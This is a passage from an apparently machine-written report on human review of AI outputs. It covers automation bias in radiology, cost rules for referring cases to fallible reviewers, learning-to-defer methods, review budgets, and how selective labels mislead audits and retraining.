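| Scans that a radiologist judged suspicious despite the tag or after the warning | 8,032 | 1,077 |
| Women recalled | 1,905 | 541 |
| Cancers found | 20 | 204 |

The first column covers radiologists' corrections of the software, and the second covers corrections prompted by the software's warnings. Radiologists recalled about 95 women for each cancer they found among scans tagged normal, and fewer than three for each cancer found after a warning. The second look was therefore more productive after a warning. The scans tagged normal contained very few cancers, so the difference doesn't show that radiologists are poor at correcting the software.

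Radiologists rejected 1,156 warnings, slightly more than half. Eisemann and colleagues do not yet know how many of the women whose warnings were rejected had cancer, and plan to find out from two to three years of follow-up. They write that the 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed, although the second radiologist might have noticed some of them.

Overall, the detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, and the recall rate was about the same. These figures are adjusted because radiologists chose when to use the AI viewer. Some read the scans tagged normal in that viewer and then switched to other software for the rest, which left more of the cancers in the comparison group. To correct for this, the researchers had to change their planned analysis to give most weight to scans that were about equally likely to be read with or without the AI viewer. The result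 held up in several checks, but it is weaker evidence than a randomised trial would provide. Some of the researchers work for Vara, the company that makes the software.

### Why the results differ

| Study | Quality of the AI's advice | Reviewers | When they saw the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schlicker and colleagues | Wrong in 10% of cases at first, 100% at the end | Students and doctors, few of them heart specialists | Before or after their own answer |
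| Beck and colleagues | Wrong in four of the seven cases analysed | Online workers | Before |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Wrong in 12 of 40 cases after a perfect start | Radiologists with varied experience | Before |
| Swedish trial | Stable; low scores rarely wrong, high scores often false alarms | Mostly experienced breast radiologists | Score before, marks after |
| PRAIM | Monitored by the maker; normal tags rarely wrong, warnings often false alarms | Screening radiologists trained on the software | Normal tag before, warning after |

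Both sets of results can be true because the experiments measured what people do when the AI is wrong, while the screening studies measured how well people and AI do together when the AI is mostly right. A radiologist who follows the software too readily will do well as long as the software is good, and badly when it fails. Neither screening study included a serious failure, so they offer little reassurance about the situation Schlicker and colleagues created.

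Timing alone cannot explain why the AI's advice helped in PRAIM but did harm in the heart-sound experiment, because in both studies it came after the person's own decision. The PRAIM software issued a warning only when its confidence was very high, in fewer than 1% of cases, and accepting a warning led to a discussion among radiologists and perhaps more tests. The heart-sound AI gave advice on every case, and accepting that advice made it the final answer. Deciding first probably works best when the later advice is rare, specific and open to further checking.

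Reviewers' skill also matters, but the evidence is mixed. Experience protected strongly against errors in the aneurysm experiment and partially in the one by Dratsch and colleagues, while Schlicker and colleagues found no measurable protection. Experience may help mainly when it is in the exact task, as it is for screening radiologists.

The type of task also matters. Sánchez concludes that AI reliably helps doctors detect things in images, and cites a trial with 685 patients in which it raised the share of colonoscopies that found a precancerous growth from 40.4% to 54.8%. In the only randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis in the review, doctors with access to GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, scored 76%, doctors without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%. The doctors with access had good advice available but mostly failed to benefit from it, which is the opposite of automation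 bias. Sánchez also notes that the evidence of harm comes from single or weakly designed studies, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

A gate changes how common errors are among the items reviewers see. The warehouse's model is wrong on 10% of all items but 35% of flagged ones, so its reviewers see errors about as often as the radiologists in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. But the warehouse's reviewers also know that the gate has flagged each item as doubtful, which should make them less trusting, and they can pick the item up. None of these studies tested reviewers in quite that position.

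### Fallible reviewers and the threshold

Chow's rule assumes that reviewers are always right. Suppose instead that they correct a share *c* of the wrong answers they see and overturn a share *f* of the right ones. If the model's answer is right with probability *p*, a review costs *r* and an error costs *e*, then the average cost of sending the case to a reviewer is

*r* + *e*[(1 − *p*)(1 − *c*) + *pf*].

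The first term in the brackets is the chance that the model was wrong and the reviewer missed it. The second is the chance that the reviewer spoiled a right answer. Accepting the model's answer costs *e*(1 − *p*) on average, so a review is worthwhile only when

*p* < (*c* − *r*/*e*) ÷ (*c* + *f*).

With perfect reviewers, *c* is 1 and *f* is 0. This gives Chow's rule again, with the earlier threshold of 0.95 for a £1 review and a £20 error. If reviewers catch 60% of errors and overturn 5% of right answers, the threshold falls to about 0.85. An answer with a 90% chance of being right then costs £2 on average if the company accepts it and £2.70 if it pays for a review. Worse reviewers should therefore receive fewer cases, although a manager worried about mistakes might want to send them more.

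The same reviewers would correct 42 of the warehouse's 70 flagged errors and change six or seven of the 130 right answers to wrong ones. With the 30 errors the gate accepted, the week would end with about 65 wrong decisions instead of 30. The company's records would show about 48 changes by reviewers but would not identify the 28 errors they had confirmed.

### A trial that could settle the question

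To test whether reviewers correct errors in real work, researchers would need to know which outputs were wrong and keep errors realistically rare. They could mix old scans with known diagnoses into radiologists' normal lists and attach wrong advice to a few of them. This would put no patient at risk, because the old cases have already been diagnosed. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) mentions a similar idea called "reliance drills", in which an organisation tests its staff for over-reliance on AI.

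The trial would randomly assign radiologists to four groups:

1. No AI.
2. Advice on every scan before the radiologist decides.
3. Advice on every scan after the radiologist decides.
4. A warning after the decision, only when the software strongly disagrees.

The wrong advice would include both missed cancers and false alarms, and all four groups would read the same set of past scans. The group without AI would show how many of these cases radiologists get right unaided, which neither Beck and colleagues nor Dratsch and colleagues could measure. For the other groups, the researchers would report *c* and *f* separately, because a single accuracy figure may not reveal a change in how readily people object.

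Distinguishing a catch rate of 60% from one of 40% would take roughly 100 planted errors per group, and more if some radiologists are much better than others. With one planted error per 100 scans, that means at least 10,000 scans per group. Most radiologists in the Swedish trial read more than 5,000 scans a year, so 32 such radiologists could read the 40,000 scans in about three months.

In a second phase, the advice on the old scans would start to fail on a date the radiologists didn't know, for example by omitting one type of cancer. The researchers would count how many cases went by before someone reported the problem. They would repeat the trial with less experienced readers and in a different kind of work, such as checking loan applications.

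If radiologists who saw advice caught about as many planted errors as radiologists working without AI, and reported the failure quickly, relying on human review, as most gate designs do, would be justified. If they caught far fewer, the good results in Sweden and Germany would be due more to accurate software than to people correcting it, and someone other than the reviewers would have to monitor the software for failures.

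## Whether fixed thresholds or learned referral use review time better

Reviewers take time and make mistakes, so it matters which cases they receive. With a fixed threshold, referral depends only on the model's score. Learned referral, which researchers call learning to defer, uses a rule trained on past decisions by both the model and the reviewers. It refers a case when the reviewer is more likely than the model to be right.

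This hypothetical day shows what either rule needs to improve. A model makes 10,000 predictions, 400 of them wrong. The gate flags 60% of the errors (240) and 20% of the correct cases (1,920), so reviewers see 2,160 cases, of which 11% are errors. They fix 70% of the errors they see and wrongly change 1% of the correct ones. At one minute per case, review takes 36 hours. About 251 errors remain: 160 that the gate accepted, 72 that reviewers missed and 19 that they introduced.

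The reviewers have removed 149 errors, or one for every 14.5 minutes of work. The table changes one figure at a time.

| Change | Review time | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36 hours | 251 |
| Gate flags 80% of errors | 37 hours | 195 |
| Gate flags 10% of correct cases | 20 hours | 242 |
| Reviewers fix 90% of the errors they see | 36 hours | 203 |
| Reviewers spoil 3% of correct cases | 36 hours | 290 |

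Catching more errors at the gate reduces the final number of errors most, and flagging fewer correct cases saves the most review time. Both depend on how well the gate's score separates right answers from wrong ones. Correct answers that reviewers change to wrong ones matter more than one might expect, because eight in nine of the cases reviewers see were already correct.

### The cost rule for fallible reviewers

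Chow's rule refers a case when the model's chance of error exceeds *r*/*e*, the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error. Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, give a version that allows for the reviewer's mistakes. If the model is right with probability *p* and the reviewer would get the case wrong with probability *q*, a review is worthwhile when

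(1 − *p*) − *q* > *r*/*e*, or equivalently *p* < 1 − *q* − *r*/*e*.

With a £1 review, a £20 error and a reviewer who is wrong 3% of the time, the threshold falls from 0.95 to 0.92. Accepting an answer with 0.94 confidence costs £1.20 on average. Reviewing it costs £1 plus 60p for the reviewer's possible mistake, so the company should accept it. (The formula in the previous section, which separates missed errors from spoiled answers, gives the same threshold if the reviewer is equally reliable whether the model was right or wrong.)

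In the invented day, reviewers get about 4% of their cases wrong, while the model would have got 11% wrong. At the same prices, the reviews cost £2,160 and prevent errors worth almost £3,000. But these error rates are averages over all the flagged cases. The model is probably wrong less often on the cases just below the threshold, so reviewing those may cost more than it saves.

*q* can also differ between cases. Suppose the warehouse's model gives a chair and a sealed radio the same calibrated confidence of 0.85. Reviewers get 2% of such chairs wrong but 14% of such radios, because they can't see inside the casing. Reviewing a chair prevents £2.60 worth of errors on average, and reviewing a radio prevents 20p worth. A single threshold of 0.92 sends both to a reviewer.

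Learned referral can outperform a threshold on well-calibrated confidence only if reviewers are more reliable on some cases than on others. Its advantage therefore depends on how much reviewers' reliability varies, and on whether a company has the records to learn where it varies.

### How learned referral works

Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, set out the standard objective, which counts the errors of whoever makes the final decision. Let *d* be 1 if the system refers a case and 0 if it does not. With the referral cost that Soen and colleagues include, training tries to minimise the average of

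(1 − *d*) × [model wrong] + *d* × ([reviewer wrong] + *r*/*e*),

where each square bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise.

Training software can't minimise this directly, because the number of errors changes in jumps as the software adjusts the model. A common substitute leaves out the penalty for referring a case and gives the model an extra output called "refer".

1. Collect past cases with the input, the correct label and the reviewer's answer.
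2. For each case, train the model to raise its output for the correct label.
3. If the reviewer was right, also train it to raise its output for "refer".
4. In use, refer a case if "refer" has the highest output.

The outputs add up to 1. With enough data and a flexible enough model, they become proportional to the probability of each category and the probability that the reviewer is right. Suppose a kettle has an 80% chance of belonging in "resell" and a reviewer has a 90% chance of classifying it correctly. The output for "resell" is 0.8 ÷ 1.9, or 0.42, and the output for "refer" is 0.9 ÷ 1.9, or 0.47. The system refers the kettle because the "refer" output is larger.

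This method retrains the whole model, which can take too much computation for a large one. Soen and colleagues study "post-hoc" referral, which leaves the model unchanged and trains only the rule that decides when to refer. Their rule scores each case, so a company can change how many cases it refers by moving the score threshold. They note that simple confidence scores can fail when the available experts are specialists or when the data have shifted.

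The records needed to train a referral rule are harder to get than the algorithm. At the warehouse, the reviewer's answer is also the label, so training a rule on the company's records would amount to assuming that reviewers are always right. The records also cover only flagged items, so they give no direct evidence about how reviewers would do on the rest. The company would have to send reviewers a random sample of all items and have somebody else establish the correct answers.

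In *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025) call this scarcity of data critical. Their method generates artificial training labels from a few decisions by each expert, then adapts to new experts from a few examples. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) describes a way to train a referral rule while asking experts for far fewer answers. Both methods reduce the number of expert decisions a company has to collect, but it still needs some.

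### CoDoC in medical screening

CoDoC, a system from Google researchers, learns when to refer a medical image to a clinician. Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023), in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, say it typically needs a few hundred past cases to learn this. Each case consists of the diagnostic AI's score from 0 (certain there is no disease) to 1 (certain there is), the clinician's opinion, and the true diagnosis, for example from a biopsy. CoDoC does not need the image, so it works with commercial products that a hospital cannot modify.

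Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, explain how it chooses which scores to refer.

1. Use the past cases to estimate how the AI's scores are distributed for each combination of true diagnosis and clinician's opinion. Smooth these estimates so that a few unusual cases don't distort them.
2. For each possible score, compare the clinician's expected accuracy with the AI's. A chosen weight determines how much a detected disease counts relative to a correct all-clear.
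3. Refer the scores at which the clinician does better.

CoDoC usually refers patients whose scores fall in a band in the middle of the scale. In an invented example, the AI might be right for 99% of patients with scores near 0.02 and clinicians for 96%, so CoDoC would use the AI's answer. Near 0.40, the AI might be right for 70% of patients and clinicians for 85%, so CoDoC would refer the patient to a clinician.

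Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on past breast scans from 25,856 women in England. Two radiologists normally read each scan, and a third opinion may settle a disagreement. The researchers counted any cancer confirmed within 39 months, including those that screening had missed.

| Method | Cancers detected | Women without cancer correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists' usual process | 67.6% | 96.1% |
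| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| CoDoC, set to reduce false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |
| CoDoC, set to detect more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |

When CoDoC detected as many cancers as the usual process, it cut the average number of readings per scan from 2.1 to 0.7. In a test with radiologists whose decisions it had not learned from, it also improved every radiologist's results, so a hospital may not need a separate rule for each one.

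These results show that using records of clinicians' decisions helps, but they are weaker evidence for using a sophisticated learning method. Once a hospital has set the band, CoDoC applies a pair of fixed thresholds. Dvijotham and colleagues compared it with a simple search for the two thresholds that gave the best combined results on past cases. With many cases to learn from, the two methods gave nearly identical results. CoDoC did better on a US collection with only 26 cancers for tuning, where its smoothing helped.

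Sometimes no threshold helps. Dvijotham and colleagues also tested CoDoC with five commercial systems that read chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis in Dhaka. It reduced false alarms for three of them but could not improve the two most accurate. To see whether a better rule would work for those two, the researchers allowed up to ten bands of scores and let the software learn from the test cases. Even with this unfair advantage, it barely improved on the AI alone. Both systems did better than the radiologists overall, and their scores did not show which cases a radiologist would read better. A rule that used other information, such as the image, might find such cases.

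All of this work used past records, and no clinician received a case that CoDoC had referred. Clinicians might read a scan differently if they knew the AI's prediction was uncertain.

### Working within a review budget

A company with three reviewers who each work eight hours can review 1,440 cases a day, not the 2,160 in the invented example. It can set a threshold to refer that number, but a system may need several checks that share the same budget. *LEASH* (Wang, Oh and colleagues, 2026) presents a method of dividing the budget for agents that operate a computer. A small model starts each task, and software hands the task to a larger model if the small one seems likely to fail. The method could also be used when cases are referred to people.

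LEASH checks the task once at the start and again after every action. If the target is to hand over a share *P* of all tasks, and the first check hands over a share *A*, the later checks should hand over a share

(*P* − *A*) ÷ (1 − *A*)

of the rest. For a target of 30% with 10% at the start, that is 0.20 ÷ 0.90, or about 22%. To set the later threshold, the researchers take the highest risk score that each task reaches on a set of past tasks. A threshold based on individual actions would hand over too many tasks, because a long task has many chances to cross it.

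At the same target handover rate, LEASH completed 6.6 to 11.9 percentage points more tasks than handing over tasks at random, though the actual rates only approximated the targets. Wang and colleagues did not compare LEASH with a rule that learns how well the larger model would do on each task, so the result supports a threshold over random choice but not over learned referral.

A budget also has a drawback that a risk limit does not. If the model gets worse and its confidence falls, a fixed threshold refers more cases and the reviewers' queue grows. A company that keeps resetting the threshold to refer 1,440 cases keeps the queue from growing but lets more errors pass the gate.

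Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, include the queue in the cost. Each new referral makes later cases wait longer, so they add this expected waiting cost, *w*, to the price of a review. The system refers a case when

*e*(1 − *p*) > *r* + *w*.

If a review costs £1, an error costs £20 and nobody has to wait, referral is worthwhile when the model's probability of being right is below 0.95. If one more referral would cause £2 worth of delay, the threshold falls to 0.85. The best policy is still a threshold on that probability, but the threshold changes with the backlog and the time left in the working period. Saketos and colleagues assume that experts are always right. A reviewer with a 3% error rate would lower both thresholds by 0.03.

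The system starts with no labelled data, so it also has to learn from the reviewed cases how accurate the model is at each confidence level. Relying too heavily on early results can make these estimates wrong. For example, if the first three reviewed answers at some confidence level are all right, the system might estimate an accuracy of 100%, stop referring such answers and never receive the labels that would correct the estimate.

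To prevent this, the algorithm uses a cautious lower bound on accuracy. If it plans for 50,000 cases, the bound is about 1% after three right answers out of three, so it keeps referring. It would need about 260 right answers in a row to raise the bound to 95%. In a test on medical questions, taking the queue into account made no difference when experts could answer each referral before the next question arrived, but it was essential for keeping costs low when they could not.

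### Reviewers who change

A rule trained on past decisions may misjudge how accurate a reviewer is now. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading breast scans at workshops, who cleared 82.7% of cancer-free scans in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. If reviewers' error rate rose by 11 percentage points on all cases, the threshold in the cost rule should fall by 0.11 in the late morning. Mou and colleagues also found nine annotators of simple photographs whose accuracy fell by more than 10 points between the first and second halves of a session, although all nine had passed the attention checks.

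One method bases referral on earlier cases as well as the current one. For each new case, a neural network receives the input and whether the reviewer's last checked decision was right, and combines these with a running summary of earlier cases. When the system accepts the model's answer, there is no new result for the reviewer, so it keeps the last known one. This rule consistently did better than standard learned referral on photographs, chest X-rays and hate speech. The reviewers in these tests were simulated, although their changes in accuracy on the photographs followed those of real annotators.

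Mou and colleagues treat time as the cause of the change, but referrals can cause it too. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) model a reviewer whose accuracy rises as they warm up and then falls with each case they receive. In one setting, with a session of 200 cases, accuracy peaks at nearly 100% after about 10 reviews, then drops to 85% after 75 and close to 70% after 115. Sending the reviewer an easy case early therefore makes a later mistake more likely. Their system learns to save referrals for harder cases, within upper and lower limits on the reviewer's workload. It was more accurate than earlier methods at the same coverage, but only with simulated reviewers who tired according to these curves.

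Staff also come and go. Dang (2026), in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, presents a method for a changing group of experts that learns only from the expert who made each decision. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) describes a method that learns who is good at which cases while keeping everyone within a long-run workload limit. These methods address weaknesses of a fixed threshold. However, a company could also give tired reviewers a break, and neither Mou and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues compared their systems with that option.

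### Same accuracy, different amounts of review

A better score can save review time even if the rule stays simple. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 audits of hospital records. In one type of audit, the system had to decide whether a patient in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave one of four verdicts and stated its confidence.

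The researchers used half the cases to choose a confidence threshold for each system, then tested it unchanged on the other half. They calculated the reliability of the system and its reviewers together as

coverage × accuracy of accepted verdicts + (1 − coverage) × reviewers' accuracy.

They assumed reviewers would be right 90% of the time. A system passed only if the lower bound of its estimated reliability was at least 76%.

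| System | Accuracy alone | AUROC | Cases reviewed | Reliability with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 0.60 | 39.2% | 82.8% |
| Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 0.68 | 29.6% | 85.6% |
| Qwen-3.7-Plus | 66.4% | 0.71 | 61.9% | 87.4% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 66.4% | 0.68 | 33.9% | 80.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 0.65 | 10.9% | 76.2% (did not pass) |

GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 differed in accuracy by 0.3 percentage points, but GPT-5.4 needed about a third more review to pass. Sonnet 5's confidence was a better guide to its own errors. Based on the table's figures, about 84% of its accepted verdicts were right, against 78% for GPT-5.4. In 1,000 audits, a hospital that chose Sonnet 5 over GPT-5.4 would need 96 fewer reviews under the same rule.

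Comparing systems at only one target can mislead, as Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 show. Qwen's confidence ranked its verdicts better than MiniMax's did, but Qwen needed far more review. Systems state their confidence in round numbers, so only a few thresholds are available, and Qwen's nearest one was much stricter than necessary. Gemini-3.1-Pro used only five confidence values and passed only by sending every case to a person. Sonnet 5's advantage over GPT-5.4 is more convincing because Sonnet needed less review and had higher estimated reliability.

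GLM-5.2 failed because its estimated reliability was barely above the target and the lower end of its uncertainty range was 72.5%. The researchers had already chosen thresholds that aimed five points above the target to allow for such uncertainty. Over a range of targets, 95% of the thresholds passed with this margin and 46% passed without it.

The review shares depend on an assumed reviewer accuracy of 90%, because nobody reviewed the referred cases. At the chosen thresholds, Sonnet 5 would still pass if reviewers were right 68% of the time, but GPT-5.4 would need them to be right 81% of the time. Assuming the same accuracy for every case also removes the main reason to use learned referral, so READY cannot show whether a learned rule would have needed less review.

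### The merits of a fixed rule

A manager can read a fixed rule, such as "send anything below 0.92 to a reviewer", and explain it to a customer harmed by a decision. An auditor can apply it to last month's scores and check that the software followed it. If two reviewers are ill, the manager can lower the threshold and use past scores to estimate how much work this will save and how many more errors will get through. Changing a learned rule may require retraining, and it may be hard to predict which cases will then go to review.

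A learned rule can also hide a decision that people ought to make openly. If reviewers are often wrong about one group of loan applicants, the rule may stop referring that group, when it would be better to train the reviewers. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) lists unequal error rates across groups and unclear accountability among the risks of referral systems. A fixed threshold can also produce unequal errors, as an earlier section showed, but an auditor can more easily trace them to the threshold.

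Fixed rules can account for how reliable reviewers are. The warehouse could use a threshold of 0.93 for chairs and 0.81 for sealed radios, based on the 2% and 14% error rates above, and lower both by a set amount when more than 100 items are waiting. Setting these rules requires some of the same records that learned referral needs, but the rules fit on one page. Fixed rules become impractical when reviewers' reliability depends on a combination of many features, which is where a learned rule is most useful.

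On present evidence, a company should probably start with thresholds of this kind. The CoDoC study, which offers the closest comparison, found almost no difference between smoothed and plain thresholds when there were enough cases, and the more ambitious methods have mostly been tested with simulated reviewers.

### A direct comparison

A fair comparison would test three rules with the same model, reviewers and number of referrals: one threshold for all cases, separate thresholds for each category based on reviewers' records, and a learned rule trained on the same records.

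Comparing two referral rules would not require labelling every case, because the final decision is the same when both rules accept a case or both refer it. Suppose each rule refers 2,160 cases a day and they agree on 1,800 of them. Reviewers would decide the 360 cases that only the first rule refers and the 360 that only the second refers, without knowing which rule chose them. Other experts would then establish the right answers. The better rule is the one whose 360 cases yield more corrected errors, after subtracting the correct answers that reviewers changed to wrong ones. Ten such days would provide 7,200 labelled cases, easily enough to distinguish a rule that removes 250 errors from one that removes 150.

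This design would miss the effects of fatigue and backlog, which depend on everything a reviewer has received that day. To measure them, the researchers would randomly assign whole days to each rule and run the study for several months, long enough for some reviewers to leave and new ones to arrive. They would include the time spent collecting records and retraining in each rule's total hours. The comparison between the learned rule and the separate thresholds would matter most, because both use reviewers' records but only the learned rule needs a trained model.

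## Whether feedback keeps the model accurate or misleads it

Reviewer feedback improved the model in several of the experiments above, including CARE's driving task. But those experiments used benchmarks with a label for every case, so the researchers could also check cases no reviewer saw. A company with a live system often has labels only for the cases its gate flagged. Those labels can make a model look better than it is, and retraining on them can make the model worse.

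### What flagged cases leave out

In the previous section's hypothetical day of 10,000 predictions, the gate flags 240 of the model's 400 errors and accepts the other 160 among 7,840 unflagged cases. Reviewers fix 168 of the flagged errors and wrongly change 19 correct answers, so the company records 187 corrections. A manager who assumes that every uncorrected answer was right would estimate the model's error rate at 1.9%, less than half the true rate of 4%.

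Without labels for accepted cases, even perfect reviewers could show only that the model made between 240 and 8,080 errors. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) warns that accuracy figures based only on observed outcomes may be too high where accuracy matters most.

Thresholds have the same problem. If the threshold is 0.92, engineers can count the errors between 0.85 and 0.92 and decide whether to lower it, but they have no labels between 0.92 and 0.97, so they can't tell whether to raise it. As in the four-agent system, the retraining data also leave out confident errors, and reviewing another thousand flagged cases may not add any.

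Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, measured how misleading a check of flagged cases can be. A language model read 35,618 LinkedIn job adverts and marked those that offered remote work. It wrongly marked fewer than 1% of the other jobs, so anyone who checked only the marked adverts would have thought it worked well. But it missed 55% of the remote jobs. It tended to catch short adverts that mentioned remote work at the top and miss long ones that mentioned it once, and the long adverts were for better-paid jobs. As a result, an analysis based on the model's marks understated the pay advantage of remote work by nearly 40%. Marking more adverts with the same model would have made the estimate more precise without correcting this error.

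Retraining can widen such a gap. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) studies lenders, who learn whether applicants repay only for those they accept. A review gate has the opposite blind spot, because its labels come from the cases it does not accept. In the paper's simplest example, every applicant would repay, but 90% are one type and 10% another. The model has a single adjustable number, and raising it increases the predicted chance of repayment for the rare type and lowers it for the common type. With labels for everyone, the best setting gives both types the same predicted chance. A lender that accepts only the rare type sees only their repayments, so retraining pushes the number as high as it can go, and the model rejects the other 90% of applicants, who would also have repaid.

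This example is extreme, since most models have many adjustable numbers and engineers usually keep the old training data, but it proves that retraining on selected labels has no general guarantee of ending near the right model. Valdrighi and colleagues propose assuming the worst about each unlabelled case, within a range of plausible probabilities. They prove that this keeps the retrained model within a limited distance of the one that full labels would have produced. The limit gets tighter as more cases have labels or the plausible range narrows. In their lending experiments, the method did almost as well as retraining with every label.

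### Auditing accepted cases

To find out about the 160 accepted errors, the company needs an audit sample. If annotators label 500 of the 7,840 accepted cases at random, they should find about

500 × 160 ÷ 7,840 ≈ 10 errors.

Ten errors in 500 cases is a rate of 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.0% to 3.6%. The company can therefore estimate that about 75 to 285 errors passed the gate that day. At one minute per case, the audit adds just over eight hours to the 36 hours of normal review. After ten such days, annotators would have found about 100 errors, and the interval would narrow to 1.6% to 2.4%, or roughly 130 to 190 errors a day.

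The audit also helps engineers set thresholds and retrain the model. Each audited case represents about 16 accepted ones, so they can give it 16 times the weight of a flagged case. The weighted labelled data then resemble the full set of cases.

A small audit that finds no errors is weak evidence of accuracy. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), which tests AI code review, describes a second check of 40 decisions that found no disagreements, but the true disagreement rate could still be as high as about 7%. Another language model did the second check, so the agreement might also reflect shared mistakes.

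Engineers can oversample the cases most likely to be wrong, as long as they correct for this afterwards. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, gives an example in which 2% of items have clear defects. A random sample of 100 contains about two defects, so missing one changes the estimated detection rate by 50 percentage points. A sample with 40 defects measures detection much better, but engineers must reweight it before they estimate how common errors are.

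Farahat's audit covered both marked and unmarked adverts and sampled more heavily from the groups where missed remote jobs were most likely. In the largest unmarked group, one reading could represent 300 adverts, so a single mistake could noticeably change the result. Readers did not see the salaries. When a person read adverts with the salary visible, their decisions about which jobs were remote seemed to follow pay more closely, although the evidence was not conclusive.

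### Annotators who disagree or change their criteria

The audit calculation assumes that annotators are always right. Suppose they catch 70% of errors and wrongly reject 1% of correct answers, like the reviewers in the invented day. Among the 500 audited cases, they would find seven of the ten real errors and report five correct answers as wrong. Their total of 12 is close to the true count of ten, but five of the 12 are false alarms, and retraining on those would teach the model mistakes.

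The company can measure annotators' reliability by mixing in hidden test cases whose answers it already knows. If annotators catch a share *c* of the hidden errors and reject a share *f* of the hidden right answers, then

true error rate = (reported error rate − *f*) ÷ (*c* − *f*).

With 12 reported errors in 500, this gives (0.024 − 0.01) ÷ (0.70 − 0.01), or 2.0%. The result depends heavily on *f*. If *f* were 2% instead of 1%, the same 12 reports would imply an error rate of only 0.6%. Three false alarms among 300 hidden right answers would be consistent with an *f* from 0.2% to 2.9%, so a few hundred hidden cases are too few to estimate *f* precisely. Having a second person check the 12 reported errors takes less work than adding hidden cases and should remove most of the false alarms, but it won't find the three missed errors. Hidden cases also need undisputed answers, so they can't measure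 how annotators handle cases on which experts disagree.

Raw agreement between annotators can look better than it is. In an example from Jarmak, two people each pass 90 of 100 items and disagree on ten, so they agree 90% of the time. If each had passed 90 items at random, they would have agreed on 82% anyway. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance they achieved:

kappa = (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44.

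People often disagree when they judge complicated work. In *CoworkerBench* (2026), a test of AI agents in a simulated workplace, two human reviewers agreed on the verdict for 73.9% of the runs they both read. The annotators in *CulturalRiddles* (2026) agreed on how to score answers but were much less consistent in sorting them into 13 types of error (kappa 0.41), mostly because the guidelines left room for interpretation. If the warehouse's annotators disagree this much about "repair" and "recycle", the model's training data will depend partly on which annotators were working that day.

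Annotators can also agree on a label that is too broad. *Averaging Bias* (2026) examines summary sentences that people had labelled as faithful to the source. From each of two collections, the researchers checked by hand ten sentences in which five automated judges had all found an unsupported detail. They confirmed an error in four of the first ten and five of the second. The samples are tiny, but they suggest that a sentence labelled as right can contain a wrong number or leave out a condition. The judges were wrong, or too strict, in about half the cases.

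People's criteria may change as they see more outputs. An annotator who at first sends every scuffed kettle to "repair" may decide after 50 kettles that light scuffs don't matter. The model's measured error rate then changes even though the model hasn't. Jarmak recommends that experts label the same cases independently, discuss their disagreements, revise the written rules and repeat the process on fresh cases. One team of six annotators did this until kappa reached 0.88. The company should also store the version of the rules with each label. If annotators relabel a fixed set of old cases every few months, any change in those labels must come from the annotators or the rules.

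### Outcomes that the model has changed

Labels can also mislead when acting on a prediction changes the outcome, as in the first section's hospital example. Suppose the hospital's model marks 100 patients as high-risk, and 40 of them would deteriorate without treatment. Doctors treat all 100, and only 10 deteriorate. In the records, the model appears to have been right about 10 patients instead of 40. If engineers retrain on these records, the next version learns that such patients are safe, and doctors may stop treating them.

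*Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026), a review of 18 studies, reports that Kim and colleagues (2025) showed that successful models appeared to get worse because the treatments they triggered had changed the outcomes. Monitoring that accounted for this could prevent harmful retraining.

Engineers need at least a record of whether anyone acted on each prediction. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) goes further for predictions of neurological recovery. When a patient's outcome is certain, it compares the prediction with that outcome. For other patients, experts estimate what would have happened under a different treatment decision. An ordinary audit can't provide this information, because no annotator can observe an outcome that never occurred. But experts who share the beliefs that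 led to the original decision may repeat its mistake in their estimates.

### Retraining damage and replacement tests

A retrained model may fix some cases and break others. Suppose the new version in the invented day corrects 100 of the 240 flagged errors but gets 150 accepted cases wrong that the old version got right. Total errors rise from 400 to 450. If the gate flags the same cases as before, errors among them fall from 240 to 140, which looks like a large improvement, but errors that pass the gate rise from 160 to 310. The daily audit would find about 20 errors instead of 10.

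To prevent this, engineers can require the new version to beat the old one on the same labelled cases before replacing it. Those cases must include a random sample of accepted ones, because the harmful update would have passed a test on flagged cases alone. A new version can also score higher by chance. On 2,000 test cases, it might fix 40 errors and introduce 25, which raises accuracy by 0.75 percentage points. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 8% of the time.

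Jarmak recommends writing down the rule for replacing the model before seeing any results, since engineers might otherwise relax it for a version they like. They should also look at individual cases, because a good average can hide a complete failure on one important kind of work. The test set needs regular updates too, because engineers can't use a set of kettles and toasters to tell whether a new version has become worse at chairs.

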